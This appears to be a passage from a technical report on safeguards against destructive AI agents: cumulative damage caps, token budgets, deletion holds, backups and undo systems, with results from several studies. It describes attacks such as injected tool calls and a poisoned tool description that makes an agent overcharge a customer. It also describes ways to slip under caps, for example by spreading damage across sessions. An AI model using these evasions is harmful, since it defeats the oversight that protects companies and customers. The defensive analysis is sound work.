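Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 2.0 and has spent 0.5, which leaves 1.5. By default, the system multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation. The sub-agent's ceiling is therefore 1.4. Subtracting the 0.5 already spent leaves 0.9, so it can still act on the production database. If it delegates before spending anything, the next agent has 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.48 left and can reach the team document but not the customer's data.

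The proof assumes that the system accurately records and passes on how much of each limit has been used, applies the same scores to every agent and prevents tampering with the limits. Nobody has yet checked the proof by computer, though it is short enough to follow by hand.

The theorem doesn't limit the total that several sub-agents can spend when they run at the same time. If the first agent in the example starts five at once, each can have 0.9 left. That is less than the first agent's 1.5, as the theorem requires, but together they could spend 4.5. They also need a shared balance, like the one in the algorithm above, to keep the total within 1.5.

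The scores are also a poor measure of bulk damage. A production database scores only about 1.2 times as much as one customer's data, though it may hold data on thousands of customers. If each record in a 200-record clean-up scored 0.72, the job would total 144, while deleting the whole database would score 0.88. A limit high enough to allow the clean-up would also allow the deletion, which is much worse. Muruaga's system has a separate rule that requires approval for high-impact actions, which could catch the deletion. A score that grows with the number of records would deal with the problem more directly.

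Muruaga tested 99 cases of delegation, in chains of two to eight steps, and the system allowed or refused the action as expected in all of them. The larger experiments mainly tested other parts of the system, including a ban on risky combinations of actions and a check against the user's stated purpose. Muruaga inserted harmful tool calls into 609 tasks to simulate an attacker who had fully taken over the model. The system cut successful attempts to destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and successful attempts to leak it to zero. It also reduced task completion more than RATION did. In separate runs of AgentDojo tasks, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when the researcher simulated a person who could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. These figures support checking an agent's actions from outside, but they don't show how much damage the blast-radius ceiling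 would prevent on its own.

### Reserve first, settle afterwards

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out the accounting for a shared cap in more detail, but it limits the tokens a model reads and writes, which are much easier to count than damaged records. The cap is meant to guard against an attacker who runs up a company's bill by feeding its agent huge documents or fake errors that make it try again.

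Before each call to the model, the gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use. A call with 20,000 tokens of input and a maximum output of 16,000 would reserve 36,000. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the gateway counts 22,000 against the cap and releases the other 14,000. If the connection fails, the reservation stays in place until the system can confirm whether the call ran. As long as the reservations are large enough, the total can't exceed the cap.

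The same method works for bulk deletions. If a request to delete 1,000 files times out, some or all of them may already be gone. The gate should keep all the points it deducted until it has checked how many files were deleted, because an agent that got its points back immediately could delete another 1,000.

Chen and colleagues also prevent an agent from getting more budget by starting over. They divide each task into subtasks in advance, and each subtask receives its main budget only once, even if the agent retries or renames it. A separate program checks the company's own records to confirm that a subtask is complete before the next can begin. Ten percent of the total cap goes into a recovery pool for the whole task. The pool is never refilled, and an interrupted agent can draw on it at most three times.

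Researchers tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks with two models. Without attacks, it made little difference to token use or success. The best result came when attackers inserted 512 kilobytes of repetitive text into a tool's reply. With Alibaba's Qwen model, token use per task fell by 77%, from about 913,000 to 211,000, and the success rate was three percentage points lower than without the protection. The system saved far fewer tokens when attackers used fake timeout errors, only about 5% at the highest intensity.

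In one of the heaviest attacks, extra text stayed in the agent's context from one call to the next. The protection system cut token use by 22.5%, but the agent completed only 43% of tasks with it, compared with 57% without it. Attackers can therefore exploit a strict cap by using up the budget before the agent finishes its real work.

The recovery pool reduced this problem. Across the three kinds of attack, Qwen completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with the pool and between 21% and 31% without it. A company that caps damage could likewise reserve part of the allowance for finishing a job after the gate has stopped it and a person has corrected the error.

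A token budget gives almost no protection against a destructive command, because `DELETE FROM films;` takes only a few tokens whether the table holds ten films or ten million. Chen and colleagues designed their budget to limit the model's use of resources, so a company would need a separate budget for damage.

### Harm that fits under the cap

Some harmful actions look too small for any practical cap to stop. An agent that changes a supplier's bank account number edits one field in one record. If the company scores the edit like any other, it adds one point toward the cap, even though the next payment may go to a thief. A higher score would help only if someone had anticipated this danger.

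Muruaga's experiments include similar cases. Of the 18 inserted attacks that still succeeded, 12 created a calendar event during tasks that allowed the agent to make such changes. In another benchmark, 60.4% of attacks aimed at direct harm rather than data theft got through because each needed only one permitted action.

An agent can do harm without changing any record. In one attack on RATION, the attacker added a false instruction to a tool's description, directing the agent to round a customer's bill up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right bill, found a balance of $75.89 and told the customer that they owed $80. RATION allowed the lookup because it was legitimate, and it doesn't check the agent's final answer. Restoring the original tool descriptions stopped nearly all attacks of this type.

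The harm from an action that reaches many people can also be hard to score. Muruaga gives an external email a score of 0.78, with no adjustment for the number of recipients. A price list sent to one customer would get the same score as a confidential file sent to a mailing list with thousands of subscribers. The gate can get the number of subscribers if the list's software provides it, but it can't easily estimate how much harm the file would do.

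Attackers and faulty agents can also spread damage over many tasks. Muruaga's system starts each session with a clean record, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it out in another. A cap for each task has a similar weakness. If an agent receives 20 clean-up jobs a day, each capped at 300 points, it can do 6,000 points of damage without exceeding any cap. The company can add a daily cap of, say, 1,000 points across all the agent's tasks, though this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work on a busy day.

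For a change to a bank account number, a fixed rule works better than deducting points. The company can require a person to confirm every such change with the supplier, regardless of how many points the agent has left.

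## When does delaying or undoing an action work better than slowing the agent?

A rate limit can't prevent the damage when an agent deletes a whole database with one request. A cumulative cap might block the request, but only if the company counts that request heavily enough toward the cap. If both fail, the company can still recover the data, however fast the agent acted, as long as the deletion takes time to become permanent or a copy survives where the agent can't reach it.

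### Keeping a change reversible

A *soft delete* hides an object but keeps it recoverable for a set period, as Gmail's trash and Salesforce's recycle bin do. *Versioned storage* keeps the old contents whenever an object changes, so it can also reverse a mistaken spreadsheet import, which a recycle bin can't.

A *waiting period* postpones permanent deletion after someone requests it. The object may keep working in the meantime, or the service may disable it at once.

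A *separate backup* is a copy in another account or with another provider, under credentials the agent never holds. A second live database that mirrors the first is not a backup, because it copies deletions too. Restoring a backup loses any changes made since the backup, as PocketOS found when it restored a three-month-old copy.

A company can also make a large change in stages. The software around the agent changes a small sample of the records first, and a person or program checks the result before the rest goes ahead. If a share *q* of the selected records is wrong, a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong record with probability

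$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If half the records are wrong, a sample of five will include at least one wrong record 97% of the time. If only 1% are wrong, a sample of 50 will miss them all about 60% of the time, and the company would need to sample about 300 records for a 95% chance of catching one. The sample has to be random, since the first 50 rows of a sorted list might all be old test accounts. Sampling doesn't help with a storage volume, because an agent deletes the whole volume at once.

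### From Friday evening to Monday morning

A delay works if it leaves enough time to stop the agent and then restore the data from copies, and if the agent can't shorten the delay or destroy those copies.

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong customers at 6 p.m. on Friday. An employee discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, stops the agent and immediately restores everything still recoverable. If each deletion becomes permanent after a hold of *H* seconds, the company loses only the records that the agent deleted at least *H* seconds earlier. In the terms of the earlier damage formula, the permanent loss is

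$$D_{\text{lost}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T < H, \\ \min\bigl(N,\; b \times (1 + \lfloor r \times (T - H) \rfloor)\bigr) & \text{if } T \geq H. \end{cases}$$

The table shows how many of the 50,000 records are permanently lost with the script and with the slow screen agent from the earlier examples.

| Hold | Script, 480 deletions a second | Screen agent, 0.05 deletions a second |
|---|---|---|
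| None | 50,000 | 11,341 |
| One hour | 50,000 | 11,161 |
| 48 hours | 50,000 | 2,701 |
| Seven days | 0 | 0 |

The one-hour hold saves only the screen agent's last 180 deletions. The 48-hour hold, the length Railway now uses, expires for the first records at 6 p.m. on Sunday. With a seven-day hold, the company can recover every record, even if the script deleted them, and has until the following Friday evening to notice. If the script were slowed to the screen agent's pace but there were no hold, the company would still lose 11,341 records.

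A short hold is enough when somebody notices the harm quickly. PocketOS's founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, so even a one-hour hold would have saved the database. In the public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, noticed it later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. The true share of late discoveries is probably higher, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed.

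### Can the agent end the wait early?

AWS's Key Management Service, which stores encryption keys, has one of the stricter holds on deletion. Data encrypted with a deleted key becomes unreadable. AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, with 30 as the default, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. An agent can shorten the period to seven days but no further, which leaves time for someone to cancel the deletion after a weekend away, but not after a two-week holiday.

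AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before deleting keys, whether the request comes through the web console or the command line. According to AWS's instructions, a console user can select several keys, and the console warns the user how many of them were used recently. The command-line response in AWS's example gives the deletion date but no such warning, so an agent using commands gets the same delay with less information.

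Keys can't encrypt or decrypt anything while they await deletion, so the waiting period prevents permanent loss but not an outage. The outage may shorten the stopping time, because someone will investigate why the company's software has stopped working. If an object keeps working until the end of its waiting period, the service should notify a person, or the period may pass unnoticed.

Google Cloud gives the owner of a deleted project about 30 days to restore it, whether the deletion came from the console or a command. Some of the project's stored files can disappear sooner.

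Gmail's 30-day trash protects much less against an agent, because an API agent with full access can bypass it and a screen agent can empty it with a few more clicks.

An agent can also damage copies kept beside the original. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that Git, for example, keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete or overwrite.

### Building undo into agents

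In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed undo as an alternative to approving every action. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their software lets an agent act first and the user reverse the result afterwards.

To undo a web API request, GoEX looks up the reverse request in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes the reverse request, and GoEX records whether it worked. The right reversal isn't always obvious. Undoing a Slack message means deleting it, and a request that deletes the wrong number of messages would do new damage.

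For a database, GoEX can either generate a reversing command or leave the transaction open until the user accepts it. Leaving it open guarantees a clean reversal but can keep other users waiting. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, Patil and colleagues limit the agent's permissions in advance, which they call "damage confinement". They didn't measure how often undo succeeded.

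Later systems have been tested, mostly on files. The system in Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copies the working folder before each risky command and restores it if the command fails. It recovered from all 20 failures in the test. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, an increase of 39%, although Yan reports the overhead as 14.5%. A serious gap is that the system discards the copy whenever a command finishes without an error, so it couldn't restore a folder that the agent deleted by mistake.

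YoloFS, the system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the agent's changes, so it doesn't need an error to trigger recovery. Until then, the agent sees its changes as though they had happened and can undo its own mistakes, but it can't accept the changes itself.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 jobs that looked routine but caused hidden damage, such as running a formatting tool that deletes documentation. After seeing a list of changed files, the agent reversed the damage in eight. In one of the other three, a script deleted the original source code after copying it, and the agent considered this normal for that kind of job. The user could still have rejected the change. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to spot than it would be in a real project. Reading and writing files was at most 2% slower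 than on an ordinary file system.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the holding area to messages and other effects outside the computer. The researchers tested it on 45 risky jobs they designed themselves. Without Cordon, the agent carried out the harmful action in every job. Cordon held the harmful action in all 45 jobs for a check of the whole task, including mass deletions whose commands looked harmless but which exceeded a limit on the number of files. When the testers approved every held action, the average task time rose 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

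In tests of recovery from failed file changes, Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to roll back, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the agent couldn't resume in any trial. Git restores only the files it tracks, so anything new the failed step had created remained.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore the agent's memory along with its files. When they let an agent retry 50 engineering tasks on which it had got stuck, it recovered in 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without. On their full set of tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

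Restoring only the agent's memory was worse than restoring nothing, with a success rate of 43.9%. The agent then worked as though its later changes had never happened, even though the changed files were still there. Any company that restarts a misbehaving agent without undoing its changes runs this risk. In these tests, an outside checker told the agent when its work was wrong, so the results provide little evidence about errors that nobody has detected.

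Agents that click need a different kind of undo, because they may not have access to the files or database behind the screen. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that reverses earlier steps with further clicks, such as unticking a box on a form that the agent hasn't submitted. Before it starts, it shows the user which effects it can't reverse.

These results aren't comparable, since each group tested its own system on its own tasks. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that researchers usually study rollback as a mechanism and rarely measure how well it works. It suggests borrowing measures from databases, such as how often recovery succeeds and how much data it loses.

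### When undo does new damage

A company that restores Friday's database on Monday also erases the orders that arrived over the weekend. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced this problem with small text files. In all eight cases, an agent edited a file, someone else changed it later, and restoring the original version erased that person's work.

A more selective method removed only the agent's edit. It preserved the later work in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. To avoid losing later work, the company should likewise restore the deleted customers individually if it can, and replace the whole database only as a last resort.

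Undoing an action also requires knowing whether it happened. A payment service may complete a transfer but lose its connection before confirming it. If the agent assumes the transfer failed and tries again, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations in 12 kinds of business task. Small open-weight models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they correctly finished only 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of runs.

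An *idempotency key* can prevent this. The agent's software attaches this label to a request so that the service can detect repeats and carry out the request only once. With keys, the models recovered in every wire-transfer run that they could normally complete, compared with 65% under plain retrying. But only three of the 12 tasks used services that supported the keys. An agent that cancels a payment it isn't sure it made needs the same care, or it may issue two refunds.

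A company can't tell from the name of an action whether it is reversible. Even closing a browser tab can be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs without saving, and reopened them with the browser's own restore feature. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

### What nobody can take back

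Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Sent messages and leaked documents fail the last condition even with perfect backups.

Waghmare and Sufi's collection includes 203 tools that change something, and they label 115 of these irreversible. The labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts. Most of the ratings that differed were stricter than the drafts, so a company should be cautious about calling an action reversible.

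Delay still works for many such actions if it comes before them. A mail system can hold messages in an outbox, and a bank can hold a payment to a new recipient. The hold must be longer than the stopping time. Gmail's Undo Send holds a message for at most 30 seconds, which helps someone who spots a wrong address right after clicking Send but not someone who looks at the screen an hour later.

Sometimes a second action can limit the harm. A company can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless. A refund may return the money from a mistaken payment, but only if the recipient or the payment service cooperates. A company can't replace a customer's medical history, though. To protect secrets, it has to stop the agent from reading the file, and YoloFS can ask the user before the agent reads it. Physical actions, such as unlocking a door or dispensing a drug, also need a check beforehand.

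Privacy law can conflict with long holds. EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. A seven-day hold may comply, but keeping old versions indefinitely may not. Companies can set expiry dates for their copies and let a person, but not the agent, erase data early.

Delay also gets in the way of useful work. A customer with an urgent question can't wait seven days for an email. If an agent has to free space on a full disk, moving files to the trash doesn't free any, which gives the agent a reason to empty the trash. Some actions shouldn't wait, such as cancelling a stolen key or freezing an account during a fraud. The hold should therefore depend on the action, with a long one for permanent deletion and none for emergency shutdowns.

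### Which safeguard for which harm?

| Harm | Most useful safeguard | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A retry loop runs up a bill | Cumulative cap on spending | Charges up to the cap |
| A script deletes records one by one | Cumulative cap, with undo for what gets through | Disruption until someone restores the records |
| One request deletes a database or volume | Delay, with a separate backup | An outage, and recent work if only the backup survives |
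| An import overwrites good data | Undo from earlier versions | Later changes to the same records |
| A slow error continues for weeks | Cumulative cap across tasks, with undo from long-lived backups | Errors too small to reach the cap |
| An agent emails thousands of people | Delay in an outbox, with a cap on recipients | Messages that leave before anyone checks |
| An agent makes one large payment | Delay until a person approves it | Payments that the person approves by mistake |
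| An agent copies many private files | Rate limit on reading, with a cumulative cap | Everything it copies before the limit or cap stops it |
| An agent leaks one password | None of the four; block access beforehand | Any use of the password before the company replaces it |
| An agent causes a physical effect | Delay until a person approves it | Emergencies in which waiting is also dangerous |
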